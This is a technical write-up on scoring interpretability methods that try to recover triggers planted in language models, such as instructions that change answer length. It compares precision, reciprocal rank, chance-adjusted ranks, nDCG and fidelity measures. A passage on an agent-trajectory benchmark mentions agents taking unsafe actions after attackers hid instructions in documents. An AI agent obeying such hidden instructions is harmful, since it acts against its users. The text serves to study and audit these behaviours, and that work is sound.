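Precision heavily penalizes methods that return long lists of rules. In the first version of Sovrano's paper, RuleSHAP's shortest set, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, had 943 rules. Even if it had included an exact match for each of the 14 pairs, its precision would have been 1.5%.

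Calculating precision also means assuming that the key is complete. Rorseth and colleagues tested their method on 50 questions that supposedly required facts from two documents. They supplied those two documents and three irrelevant ones, and looked for combinations that always led to a correct answer. The key contained the eight combinations, out of 32 possible, that included both necessary documents. The method found nearly all the expected rules, but its precision was much lower because it also found many others.

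Many of those unexpected rules correctly described what the system did, but the scoring counted them as errors. One question asked whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first. The key required a document about each band, but some of the supposedly irrelevant documents dated Beastie Boys songs to before 1996, when The Shins formed. The model could therefore answer correctly without the main document about the Beastie Boys. In other cases, the model guessed the answer despite its instructions, probably from what it had learned in training.

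Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, had a similar problem scoring language models that list the rules in a prompt. The models had to copy the rules that had explicit labels and identify any that didn't, but the answer key covered only the labelled ones. Scoring the whole list would have penalised the models for identifying unlabelled rules, as the task required.

Sarkar therefore calculated precision only for the rules that a model said it had copied. Average precision was 0.82 and average recall was 0.86. This choice had a large effect for Mistral Large 3. Its precision was 0.83 and its recall was 0.84, but its F1 score, which combines the two, was only 0.65 when calculated over the whole list.

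With a planted trigger, running the system without the added instruction can help identify true rules that are missing from the key. When Sovrano did this, GPT-4o tended to write longer answers about common topics. A rule describing this tendency could still be true after he planted a trigger for length, but it would lower the method's precision and, if it ranked above the trigger, push the trigger down a place. A scorer can set such rules aside after confirming them on new topics, if the plan allows for this from the start.

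### Decisions to write down before scoring

| Decision | Strict choice | Lenient choice | Example affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conditions | require every condition | accept any one condition | A |
| Additional conditions | accept none | accept them if the rule covers a minimum share of the trigger's inputs | B limited to an interdisciplinarity of 3 |
| Thresholds | require agreement on every possible score | require agreement only on scores in the data | "positivity above 0.6" when no topic scores 3 |
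| Triggers with gaps | require every part, in one rule or several | accept any part | "interdisciplinarity exactly 3" |
| Correlated features | accept only the trigger's own features | accept equivalents listed in advance | negativity in place of positivity |
| Direction of effect | require the direction in the key | ignore direction | B as a rule for shorter answers |
| True rules outside the key | count them as errors | set them aside after a separate test | longer answers about common topics |

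The written plan should give the units of any tolerance. Sarkar found that the documentation for one of his own tests described the tolerance as a percentage, while the program used a fixed amount. Of 98 cases, 80 passed under the percentage tolerance and 50 under the fixed one.

Where the choice is debatable, the scorer can report both results. Sarkar did this for prompts without labels, where a model might call the same section "SECTION_WHEN_TO_USE" in one run and "RULE:WHEN_TO_USE" in the next. Ignoring prefixes and punctuation raised the average overlap between runs only from 0.22 to 0.25, so naming differences explained little of the disagreement. The looser comparison also made mistakes, such as treating different names as identical because it discarded characters outside the basic Latin alphabet. A scorer can catch many such mistakes by first running the matching program on a few handmade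 rules, such as A to D and the examples in the table, and checking that it accepts and rejects the right ones.

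## Scoring by position in the list

The exact rule in the earlier list of four, B, comes third. Its reciprocal rank (RR) is one divided by its position, or 1/3 (0.33). A list with no match gets 0. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average RR over all the ground-truth pairs. If a method ranked one trigger at position 1, ranked another at position 3 and did not find the last of the three, its MRR would be (1 + 1/3 + 0)/3, or 0.44.

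RR@k is RR with a cutoff. It equals RR if the first match is in the top k places and 0 if it is lower, and MRR@k is the average of these scores. B has an RR@1 of 0 and an RR@3 of 0.33. Sovrano reports MRR@1, MRR@3 and MRR@10, counting only exact recovery as a match.

MRR@1, called Hit@1 in other benchmarks, is the easiest of these to interpret because it is the share of triggers that came first. RuleSHAP's MRR@1 of 0.79 for GPT-4o means that 11 of the 14 triggers came first.

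MRR comes from research on question answering. Voorhees (1999), in *The TREC-8 Question Answering Track Report*, describes a competition in which each system returned five ranked answers to each question. A system's score for a question was the reciprocal rank of its first correct answer, or 0 if all five were wrong. This made sense because a person with a factual question usually needs only one correct answer.

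An auditor looking for an unknown rule does not know when to stop, because the trigger looks like any other rule in the list. Sovrano recommends treating extracted rules as hypotheses and testing them with targeted experiments. The auditor could test the rules in order until one was confirmed. If the tests were always accurate and the trigger were the only true rule, its position would be the number of tests needed, and its RR would be the share of those tests that confirmed a rule.

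### The weight of first place

MRR depends mostly on how many triggers come first. Suppose one method ranks two triggers 1st and 10th, and another ranks both 2nd. The first method scores higher, with an MRR of 0.55 compared with 0.50, but the auditor would need 11 tests to find both triggers with the first method and only 4 with the second.

Moving a trigger from second place to first adds 0.50 to its RR. Moving it from 400th place to third adds only 0.33, even though hardly anyone would read far enough down the list to find it in 400th place.

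The same MRR can also come from very different results. An MRR of 0.5 could mean that every trigger came second, or that half came first and the method missed the rest. Two triggers in second place and one in third add as much to the score as four in third place, so a higher MRR does not always mean that a method found more triggers. Publishing the position of every trigger removes this ambiguity, and with 14 pairs the list fits on one line.

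### The dispute over averaging

Some researchers in information retrieval, the field that studies search engines, think nobody should average reciprocal ranks. Fuhr (2017), in *Some Common Mistakes In IR Evaluation, And How They Can Be Avoided*, objects that the steps between scores are not comparable. Falling from first place to second lowers the score by 0.5, and so does falling from second place to not appearing in an endless list. An average treats these two drops as equal, and Fuhr argues that we have no reason to think they are.

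Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, propose converting such scores to a scale with equal steps before averaging them. With a cutoff of 10, a trigger has eleven possible outcomes, from first place, which would score 1, through second place at 0.9 and tenth place at 0.1, to missing, which would score 0. The method that ranked its two triggers 1st and 10th would still average 0.55, by coincidence, but the method that ranked both 2nd would now win with an average of 0.90.

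Sakai (2020), in *On Fuhr's Guideline for IR Evaluation*, replied that researchers should not treat Fuhr's recommendations as absolute rules. Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, defended the averages more directly. He argued that a score is a number someone assigns to a ranking to represent its usefulness. If a match in first place is twice as useful as a match in second place, 1 and 0.5 are the right numbers and averaging them is legitimate.

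Moffat's reply seems right, because equal steps are also an assumption about usefulness. They imply that falling from first place to second does as much harm as falling from ninth to tenth. But his reply also means that anyone who reports MRR should be able to say why usefulness falls in proportion to 1/rank, which is hard to justify for an audit. If each test takes an hour, every extra place adds an hour, which favours equal steps. If the auditor will only look at the top rule, RR@1 is the right score.

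The dispute does not affect MRR@1, because it is a share of triggers, which both sides accept as meaningful. For larger cutoffs, a scorer can compare the methods on both scales. If the same method scores best on both, the choice of scale does not matter for that comparison.

### What a random order would score

A method can get a respectable MRR by luck when the list is short. SHAP ranks only eleven features in Sovrano's study. If only one of them is relevant and the order is random, it is equally likely to be in any of the eleven places. The expected RR is therefore the average of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/11, which is 0.27.

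The expected score rises when several features are relevant and any of them earns credit. Two relevant features can occupy 55 pairs of places. The better-placed feature is first in 10 of these pairs, second in 9, third in 8, and so on. The expected RR is (10 × 1 + 9 × 1/2 + 8 × 1/3 + ... + 1 × 1/10)/55, or 0.40. The same calculation for three relevant features gives 0.51.

| Relevant features among eleven | Chance level of RR@1 | Chance level of RR@3 | Chance level of RR | Raw RR of 0.55 after adjustment for chance |
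|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

The last column subtracts the chance level from the score and divides the difference by the largest possible improvement over chance, so a random order gets 0 on average and a perfect one gets 1. Beddar-Wiesing, Moallemy-Oureh and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Evaluation Measures for Machine Learning*, call a measure chance-corrected when it explicitly subtracts the performance expected by chance, as this column does. The correction is needed because a raw score of 0.55 is fair when one feature is relevant but barely better than chance when three are.

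This matters for Sovrano's SHAP scores on the six non-convex pairs, where MRR@10 is between 0.52 and 0.60, depending on the language model. The conditions in that template use three features: commonality, positivity and interdisciplinarity. If all three earned credit for every output property, a random order would score 0.51 and SHAP would be barely better than chance. If only one feature earned credit for each property, a random order would score 0.27 and SHAP would be well above chance. Sovrano says a feature earns credit if it is relevant to the behaviour, but does not give the number of relevant features for each pair.

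The univariate template avoids this problem because its condition uses only commonality. SHAP's scores for this template match a single ranking for each model, in which commonality comes 1st for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, 2nd for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 4th for Llama 3.1 70B and 7th for Llama 3.1 8B. Fourth place gives an RR of 0.25, slightly below the chance level of 0.27, even though the average place in a random order is sixth. This is because a random order occasionally puts the right feature first, and the resulting RR of 1 raises the average considerably.

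The overall averages for SHAP and for the rule-extraction methods differ in what counts as a match, and they also seem to weight the templates differently. For GPT-4o, SHAP has an MRR@1 of 1.00 on univariate triggers, 0.40 on conjunctive ones and 0.33 on non-convex ones. Averaging over the 14 pairs (3 univariate, 5 conjunctive and 6 non-convex) would give 0.50, but Sovrano reports 0.42. That figure fits an average over 12 cases, in which the univariate template counts once instead of three times, and the figures for the other models fit the same weights.

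The effect of a cutoff also depends on the length of the list. A cutoff of 10 excludes only the last place in SHAP's ranking of eleven features, but it excludes 95% of the places in a list of 200 rules. If a randomly ordered list contained one matching rule, the expected RR would be about 0.03 for 200 rules and 0.004 for 2,000. An MRR@10 of 0.55 would therefore be much more impressive for a method that returns rules than for one that ranks eleven features.

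Even these low figures apply only when the right rule is somewhere in the list. A method that returns rules must construct the right one from many possible combinations of features and thresholds. Shuffling its rules shows how much the ranking contributes, but doesn't measure the method's success in finding the right rule.

Knowledge graph researchers faced the same problem. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as a drug and the disease it treats, and a common test asks a model to rank every candidate for a missing link. Tenth place is a much better result among 20,000 candidates than among 20. *On the Ambiguity of Rank-Based Evaluation of Entity Alignment or Link Prediction Methods* (Berrendorf et al., 2020) therefore compares a model's mean rank with the mean rank expected from a random order. *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction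 in Knowledge Graphs* (Hoyt et al., 2022) extends the adjustment to other measures, including reciprocal rank.

The two adjustments can give conflicting results. With commonality ranked fourth among eleven features, the adjusted mean rank is 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, because fourth is three places below the top and the random average is five places below it. The adjusted RR is −0.03, slightly below chance. Adjusting for chance makes tasks of different sizes easier to compare, but the evaluator must still decide how much first place should be worth.

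### Ties and missing rules

Several rules or features can have the same importance. Suppose that A, B, C and D all had the same weight and the method ranked its rules by weight. B could then be placed anywhere from first, with an RR of 1, to fourth, with an RR of 0.25. Averaging the RR over all possible orders gives 0.52, while averaging the four positions first and then taking the reciprocal gives 0.40.

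Placing the correct item first among tied items is dangerous, because a method that gave every feature the same importance would get a perfect score. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues reported a real case in *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (2020). Some neural networks gave many wrong candidates the same score as the right one, and the evaluation code put the right one at the top of the tie. Sun and colleagues proposed ordering tied candidates at random. For a short list, the scorer can instead average the score over all possible orders of the tied items, which gives the same result every time.

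Ties are likely when an explanation method gives most features an importance of zero. If SHAP gave nonzero attributions to three irrelevant features and zero to the other eight, including commonality, commonality could rank anywhere from 4th to 11th. Many programs break such ties by the order of the columns in the data file. If commonality were the first of the tied columns, it would get an RR of 0.25 despite an attribution of zero. A stricter scorer could treat any feature with zero importance as missing.

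Missing rules and rules ranked very low get almost the same score. A trigger in 400th place has an RR of 0.0025 and a missing one has an RR of 0, and any cutoff below 400 removes this difference. But the two failures have different causes. In RuleFit and RuleSHAP, the trees may never produce the trigger, the lasso may give it a weight of zero, or the ranking may put it too low. When RR@10 is 0, searching for the trigger after each of these steps is worthwhile, because a better ranking formula would help only in the third case.

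The ranking formula can greatly change the score, even when the rules and their weights stay the same. RuleFit multiplies a rule's weight by its standard deviation, while RuleSHAP uses the weight alone, because Sovrano did not want to penalise triggers that affect few topics. If the trigger fires on 10% of topics and has a weight of 100, and a wrong rule fires on 50% and has a weight of 70, RuleFit's formula gives the trigger an importance of 30 and the wrong rule 35. The trigger therefore ranks second, for a reciprocal rank of 0.5. RuleSHAP's formula ranks it first, which doubles the reciprocal rank to 1.

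A difference in MRR between RuleFit and RuleSHAP can therefore come from the rules they extract, the way they rank those rules, or both. Ranking both lists by the same formula would separate these effects. A scorer should also choose the formula before seeing the scores. Sovrano tried several ways of combining SHAP's attributions across topics and found that the mean plus the standard deviation gave the highest MRRs, which was one of his reasons for using it in RuleSHAP. Choosing a formula on the same triggers used for testing can make the results look better than they would be on new triggers.

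### Everything below the first match

RR depends only on the position of the first match, so a list with B in first place gets an RR of 1 whether the next hundred rules are true or false. In the GPT-4o list described earlier, for example, the exact trigger for answer length comes first. The sixth rule associates shorter answers with topics that score at least 3 for commonality and at most 2 for interdisciplinarity, but the planted instruction about length does not depend on interdisciplinarity. The sixth rule might describe a side effect of another instruction, or it might be false, but the RR is 1 in either case.

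Sovrano's original claim that exact matching never overestimates a method's faithfulness therefore holds only for a single matching rule, and only if the model follows the planted trigger. An explanation method returns a list of rules, and MRR gives the list full marks if the first rule matches, even if all the others are wrong. The current version of the paper makes the weaker claim that the measure is conservative because it can miss rules functionally equivalent to the trigger.

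The RR can also understate how much a reader learns before reaching the exact match, because narrower variants listed before the correct rule lower the score as much as irrelevant rules would. The second, third and fifth rules in the GPT-4o list all contain both of the trigger's conditions, "commonality at most 2" and "positivity at least 3", along with extra restrictions. If these three had come first and the exact trigger fourth, the RR would have been 0.25, even though a reader would have seen both conditions in each of the first three rules.

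SHAP's scores have the opposite problem, because one relevant feature is enough for a perfect score. Scoring each feature separately would help. If commonality came first and positivity last, their reciprocal ranks would be 1 and 0.09, and the gap would show that the method had found only half of the trigger.

### Other measures for the same ranking

Many other measures use position, and they can disagree about which of two rankings is better. The next table compares two rankings of Sovrano's eleven features for the simplified trigger, "commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3". One puts commonality 1st and positivity 10th, and the other puts them 2nd and 3rd. The remaining nine features have no effect.

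| Measure | Question it answers | Ranks 1 and 10 | Ranks 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal rank | How soon does the first relevant feature appear? | **1.00** | 0.50 |
| Precision at 3 | What share of the top three features are relevant? | 0.33 | **0.67** |
| Recall at 3 | What share of the relevant features are in the top three? | 0.50 | **1.00** |
| Relevance rank accuracy | With two relevant features, what share of the top two are relevant? | 0.50 | 0.50 |
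| Average precision | How few irrelevant features come before each relevant one? | **0.60** | 0.58 |
| nDCG | How near the top are the most important features? | **0.84** | 0.68 |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | How far down are the relevant features on average? | 5.5 | **2.5** |
| Kendall's tau | How often does the ranking put two features in the right order? | 0.16 | **0.79** |

The ranking that puts commonality first does better on three measures, the one that has both features near the top does better on four, and the two tie on one. Someone who only wanted to know whether commonality mattered could reasonably prefer the first ranking, but the second is better for reconstructing the whole trigger because its top three features include everything needed.

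Average precision is the mean of the precisions at the positions of the relevant features. For ranks 1 and 10, these precisions are 1/1 and 2/10, so the average is 0.60. For ranks 2 and 3, they are 1/2 and 2/3, so the average is 0.58. Unlike RR, average precision counts both features, but it still gives heavy weight to first place. If positivity fell from 10th place to 11th in the first ranking, that ranking's average precision would drop only to 0.59 and it would still score higher than the second.

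Precision and recall at a cutoff ignore the order of the features above the cutoff. Relevance rank accuracy, which researchers use mainly to score heat maps for images, sets the cutoff at the number of relevant items. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but when only two features are relevant, the only possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1.

Mean rank needs a convention for missing items, and a single bad result can dominate it. A method that ranked three triggers first and a fourth 400th would have a mean rank of about 101, worse than a method that ranked all four 100th. The first method's MRR would be 0.75, and the second's would be 0.01. The first method's median rank would be 1, which would hide the failure. This is another reason to publish the individual positions.

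Kendall's tau compares the order of two rankings, pair by pair. The key ranks commonality above positivity, because its average attribution is larger, and both above the nine features with no effect. Those nine have no order among themselves, so only 19 of the 55 pairs count. The ranking with the two features in places 1 and 10 has 11 of these pairs in the right order and 8 in the wrong order, so its tau is (11 − 8)/19, or 0.16. The other ranking has 17 right and 2 wrong, which gives 0.79.

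Heuss, de Rijke and Anand (2024), in *RankingSHAP*, describe Kendall's tau as common in work on interpretability and use it to measure how much a search model's results change when features are hidden. They also object to treating attributions only as a selection of features, which ignores their relative importance. In their example, two models rank job applicants using each applicant's university and whether the applicant meets the job requirements. One model uses the university to make grades from different institutions comparable, while the other discriminates against one university and favours another. A list of the top two features would probably be the same for both models, but the biased model gives more weight to the university than to the job requirements. RR with credit for any relevant feature would not show this difference either, because it gives full marks when either feature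 ranks first.

### Partial credit for near misses

Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, can give more credit for some items than for others. In the table above, commonality is worth 3 points and positivity 2, because the average attribution of commonality is one and a half times that of positivity. To give less credit further down the list, the scorer divides each item's points by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its position. This divisor is 1 for first place, 2 for third and about 3.5 for tenth. The nDCG is the total of the divided points, as a fraction of the total for the best possible order.

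Search benchmarks use graded points because yes-or-no judgments can be too crude. Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, built a test of whether search systems find the right passages in medical guidelines for nurse-midwives. At first, each passage was marked either relevant or not. On a question about alternative doses of iron and folic acid, three passages counted as relevant: a footnote with the exact formulation, a section half filled with storage advice, and a note that never mentioned a dose. Ren then switched to a scale from 0 to 6, on which they scored 6, 4 and 2.

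The same approach could give partial credit to near misses in a list of rules. Suppose the exact rule B is worth 3 points, C, which has the right features but one wrong threshold, is worth 2, and A and D, which have one condition each, are worth 1. The list A, C, B, D has an nDCG of 0.81, compared with an RR of 0.33. The nDCG seems fairer to a list whose second rule is nearly right.

But 0.81 is only slightly above the lowest nDCG possible for these four rules. Putting B last and C third gives 0.76. Any order scores well because all four rules earn points, so a scorer would need to report the lowest possible score or the average for a random order next to the result. The score also depends on how many points each rule is worth, which is a matter of judgment. If B were worth 7 points, C 3 and the others 1, a common way to emphasise the best items, the original list would score 0.69.

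### Planted words and the number to be found

The choice of measure matters most when a trigger has several parts. In *"Will You Find These Shortcuts?"* (2022), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted artificial words in the training data of text classifiers so that the words determined the label. In the simplest version, one word was enough. In another, the word counted only if a second word was also present, and in a third, the order of two words decided the label. They trained BERT and an LSTM, an older type of neural network, on these texts and checked that both had learned the shortcuts.

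They then ran explanation methods that rank every word in a text and measured precision at the top of the ranking. For a shortcut of two words, a method that ranks one of them first and the other 50th has a reciprocal rank of 1 but a precision of 0.5 in the top two places. Precision is the better measure here because a developer who saw only one of the words would not understand the shortcut.

In these 2022 results, some of the most popular configurations did poorly even on single-word shortcuts. A simple method that other researchers had dismissed worked remarkably well for BERT. It uses the size of the gradient to measure how sensitive the output is to each word. The test was harder in one respect than ranking eleven features, because a text can contain hundreds of words. In a 200-word text with one planted word, a random order would put that word first 0.5% of the time.

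### One cause or a chain of causes

A more recent benchmark scores the main cause and the contributing causes separately. For *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1,351 records of AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks in several steps. Each record ends with the agent doing the user's task, taking an unsafe action or refusing to act. An explanation method has to rank the earlier steps by how much they contributed to that behaviour.

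The key gives one primary cause for every record, such as an instruction an attacker hid in a document. For some unsafe actions, it also lists a chain of other contributing steps. The benchmark scores the primary cause with Hit@1 and MRR, and the chain with recall in the top three places and average precision, whose mean over many records is called MAP. The key is less certain than a planted trigger, because language models helped write it, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some records have other plausible explanations.

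Two simple methods were tried. The incremental method reveals the steps in order and measures how much each one raises the probability of the final behaviour. The leave-one-out method removes one step at a time and measures how much the probability falls.

For refusals, the incremental method ranked the primary cause first in only 15% of records, yet its MRR was 0.505. The other 85% therefore had an average RR of about 0.41, not far below the 0.5 they would have had if the primary cause had always ranked second. Hit@1 and MRR can also rank two sets of results in opposite orders. When the primary cause of a refusal came immediately before it, the incremental method had a Hit@1 of 0.180 and an MRR of 0.554. When the primary cause of an unsafe action was further back, the method had a higher Hit@1, 0.301, but a lower MRR, 0.527.

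The number of candidate steps also varies, so the chance level does too. With two candidates, a random order would have an MRR of 0.75. In 117 of the 409 records in which the agent did the user's task, the only earlier steps were typically the system's instructions and the user's request, and both methods scored 1.000. Chen and colleagues describe these 117 records as a near-deterministic check instead of a typical test. Without them, the leave-one-out method's Hit@1 for the group falls from 0.372 to 0.120.

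The benchmark's refusals come from two sources, Stage and Canary. The incremental method has a higher MRR on Canary (0.560) than on Stage (0.487), but the difference may reflect Canary's shorter records. The median record has 7 steps in Canary and 18 in Stage. If every record had the median length and the refusal came last, a random order would score 0.41 on Canary and 0.20 on Stage. After adjusting for chance, the method would score about 0.26 on Canary and 0.36 on Stage, which reverses the comparison. These figures are approximate because the real records vary in length.

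The chain scores show differences between methods that MRR alone does not capture. For unsafe actions in Stage, the leave-one-out method was better than the incremental method at finding the primary cause, with an MRR of 0.749 compared with 0.527, and at finding the later steps that carried out the action. But it was worse at finding the steps through which the attacker's influence had spread, with a recall in the top three of 0.214 compared with 0.469. An investigator who chose between the two methods by MRR would therefore have missed more of these steps.

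Recall and average precision can differ in the same way as Hit@1 and MRR. On 30 attack chains from a third source, AgentDojo, the incremental method never ranked a step from the chain in its top three, so its recall was 0. Its MAP was 0.165 because average precision also counts steps ranked lower.

The benchmark also prevents a method from getting full marks for both the primary cause and the chain, because it scores both on the same ranking and the primary cause is not part of the chain. If the chain has only one step, a method that correctly ranks the primary cause first can rank that step no higher than second, which limits its average precision to 0.5. This may partly explain why, for unsafe actions in Canary, the leave-one-out method had a MAP of 0.783 for the steps that carried them out but an MRR of only 0.534 for their primary causes. Removing the primary cause from the ranking before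 scoring the chain would make full marks for both possible.

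## Checking whether the extracted rules fire on the same inputs

Reciprocal rank with exact matching counts a nearly right rule as a miss, even if the rule is good enough for deciding which answers need correcting. Sovrano therefore also reports functional fidelity, which measures the extent to which the highest-ranked rules fire on the same inputs as the planted trigger, whatever their wording.

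### Combining the top rules

A scorer calculates functional fidelity for one ground-truth pair at a time:

1. Choose a cutoff k and take the k highest-ranked rules for the pair's output property. Sovrano uses cutoffs of 1, 3 and 10.
2. For every topic, record whether at least one of these rules fires. This turns the k rules into a single combined rule, the top-k union.
3. For every topic, record whether it meets the trigger's condition.
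4. Count the hits, false alarms, misses and correct rejections, and summarise them with the Matthews correlation, which is the correlation between the two yes-or-no records.

The model's answers influenced which rules the method extracted, but they play no part in this comparison, which needs only the topics' ratings.

With a cutoff of 1, the union is just the top rule. In the running example, the trigger is "commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3". On its own, rule A agrees with the trigger on 21 of the 25 types of topic, rule C on 23, rule B on all 25 and rule D on 16. A rule that never fires agrees on 19.

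Larger cutoffs help when a method splits a trigger across several rules. If "exactly 1", "exactly 3" and "exactly 5" were the top three rules for the interdisciplinarity trigger, their union would match it perfectly.

### When a broad rule comes first

The union works badly for the list A, C, B, D.

| Cutoff | Rules combined | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
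| 1 | A | 6 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 21 of 25 |
| 2 | A, C | 6 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 21 of 25 |
| 3 | A, C, B | 6 | 4 | 0 | 15 | 21 of 25 |
| 4 | A, C, B, D | 6 | 13 | 0 | 6 | 12 of 25 |

B and C fire only on topics where A already fires, so the union of the top three rules scores the same as A alone, even though one of the three is the exact trigger. Adding D brings nine more false alarms and makes the union score much worse than a rule that never fires.

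This happens because adding a rule can only make the union fire on more inputs, so as k grows, misses can fall but false alarms can't. If the method had ranked the same rules in the order C, B, A, D, agreement would have been 23, 25, 21 and 12 at the four cutoffs. A scorer should therefore report agreement at several cutoffs, and can also list each rule's own agreement next to the union's to show when a broad rule has hidden a better one.

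The union also ignores the rules' weights. In the earlier example, A with a weight of +1 and "commonality at most 2 and positivity at most 2" with a weight of −1 together matched the trigger on all 25 types. The union of the same two rules is just A, which matches the trigger on 21 types.

The direction of a rule's prediction causes a similar problem. Sovrano's definition of the union does not distinguish rules that predict more of the output property from rules that predict less. The sixth rule in his GPT-4o list, for example, predicts shorter answers for topics that score at least 3 for commonality and at most 2 for interdisciplinarity. If all scores were equally common, this rule and the exact trigger would each fire on 24% of topics, and never on the same topic. Their union would agree with the trigger on 76% of topics, the same as a rule that never fires.

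Leaving out rules with the wrong direction avoids this but causes a problem for the univariate template, where the equivalent rules "commonality of 5 leads to longer answers" and "commonality at most 4 leads to shorter answers" never fire on the same topic. The scorer should reverse both the condition and the direction of such a rule before comparing it with the trigger.

Another way to build the union is to add a rule only if it raises the Matthews correlation of the whole combination, as *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* does (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026). With the four rules above, this procedure would start with B and add nothing. But using it to score a planted trigger would mean using the answer key to choose the rules. A high score would then show only that the right rule was somewhere in the list, even if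 the method had ranked it 400th.

### Agreement with the trigger or with the model

In most work on rule extraction, fidelity means agreement with the model's outputs. This idea is decades old. *J-Miner* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes classical rule extraction as fitting trees or rules to a trained model's inputs and outputs, and cites a 1995 paper by Craven and Shavlik on extracting trees from neural networks. Fidelity in this sense is separate from accuracy, because a rule that copies a model's mistakes is faithful to the model but inaccurate about the world.

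Agreement with the model and agreement with the planted trigger can differ when the model does not fully obey its instructions. In the earlier example, the model writes long answers for 90% of the topics that meet the trigger and 5% of the rest. B agrees perfectly with the trigger but correctly predicts whether the answer is long for only about 94% of topics.

The two measures can also rank rules differently. If the model ignored the instruction whenever positivity was exactly 3, C would predict every answer correctly, but B would still score higher on functional fidelity, which compares rules with the condition in the wrapper. Reporting both measures can help show whether a low score comes from the explanation method or from a model that did not follow the trigger.

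Measuring a rule's agreement with the model doesn't require a planted trigger, so an auditor can do it for any model. But the auditor needs a way to compare the rule's prediction with the model's output. For a number such as answer length, the auditor has to either choose a cutoff above which an answer counts as long or measure the size of the prediction errors.

### Matching a model's outputs for other reasons

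A rule can agree with a model just because both are usually right. J-Miner shows how large this effect can be. Gao and colleagues trained small language models as classifiers for six yes-or-no tasks, such as detecting spam or sarcasm. J-Miner translates a classifier's internal activity into words that may not appear in the text. In "the 1st twilight is soooo bad", for example, it translates the activity at "soooo" into "amazing".

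J-Miner selects the words whose presence differs most between the classifier's two predicted classes. It then gives each word a weight, sums the weights of the words present in a text, adds a constant, and predicts the class from the total. With one word per task, these rules matched the classifiers' decisions on an average of 76.7% of new texts, rising to 88.8% with 16 words.

Gao and colleagues then kept the same 16 words but fitted the weights to the true labels instead of the classifier's predictions. Agreement with the classifiers was 88.7%, almost the same as before. The classifiers were right about 92% of the time on average, so their predictions mostly matched the true labels. A rule that always gave the true label would have agreed with the classifiers on about 92% of texts, more than J-Miner's rules did, without revealing anything about how the classifiers worked.

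Cases where a classifier is wrong are more informative, because a rule that always gives the true label would disagree with the classifier on all of them. There were 281 such cases among the 3,300 test texts.

| Rule | Agreement with the classifiers on their errors | Number of cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| J-Miner, weights fitted to the classifiers' predictions | 66.2% | 186 |
| J-Miner, weights fitted to the true labels | 63.7% | 179 |
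| Words that literally appear in the text | 50.9% | 143 |

Guessing would give about 50%, so the J-Miner rules contain some information about the classifiers' errors. But fitting the weights to the classifiers' predictions accounts for only seven more cases than fitting them to the true labels. Most of the information seems to come from the 16 words, which is plausible because J-Miner read them from the classifier's activity and selected them using its predictions. For the same reason, the version with weights fitted to the true labels is not a fully independent comparison.

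The rules based on literal words are a weak comparison too, because they are much worse at predicting the classifiers' decisions overall. Some texts mislead almost any reader or model, so two unrelated classifiers may make many of the same mistakes. A better comparison would be how often an independently trained classifier of similar accuracy makes the same errors.

For planted triggers, the scorer can also compare two candidate rules on just the inputs where they disagree. Rules A and B disagree on the four types with low commonality and low positivity, and A is wrong about all four. A's overall agreement of 84% comes entirely from types that B also gets right.

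A second experiment in the J-Miner study shows that agreement can rise while the stated reasons become less accurate. Gao and colleagues trained a small language model to predict from the text alone which of the 16 words J-Miner would read. When they applied the original rule to these predictions, its output agreed with the classifiers 91.1% of the time. Training the small model to match the classifiers' verdicts as well raised agreement to 93.3%, but lowered the model's average F1 score for predicting the words from 0.686 to 0.655. The model got all 16 words right for only 17.1% of texts.

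This is possible because many combinations of words lead to the same verdict. If several strongly negative words are present, wrongly adding another negative word or leaving out a weak positive one does not change the prediction. When the more accurate version changed a rule's total, it moved the total towards the classifier's verdict 91.0% of the time, so its mistakes about the words tended to help it predict the verdict.

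### Removing features and watching the output

Gao and colleagues also tested their rules by deleting the words in the text from which J-Miner had derived a rule's most influential word. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random words. The classifier's score moved in the predicted direction more often after the chosen deletions than after the random ones, by an average of 12.45 percentage points. In one text that the classifier had marked as toxic, deleting "dark" and "shameless" reversed the decision, while deleting "won" and "best" did not. Gao and colleagues caution that one deletion can affect several words in a rule, so the test does not isolate the effect of any one of them.

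Tests of this kind are often called fidelity or faithfulness tests as well, and they can contradict one another. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare three of them:

- Infidelity measures how badly the attributions predict the change in the output when features change. Lower is better.
- Sufficiency measures how far the output falls when only the most important features remain. Lower is better.
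- Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls without the most important features. Higher is better.

Their example model has four features and outputs 20 for the input in question. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, respectively. Three explanations give these features different attributions, and the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests use each explanation's top two features.

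| Attributions to features 1 to 4 | Top two features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each test. The attributions in the top row match the four individual changes exactly, so infidelity is zero. But keeping only features 1 and 2 produces an output of only 1, so the same explanation has the worst sufficiency score. Shanklin and colleagues constructed the model to prove that such reversals can happen, and it is not evidence of how common they are.

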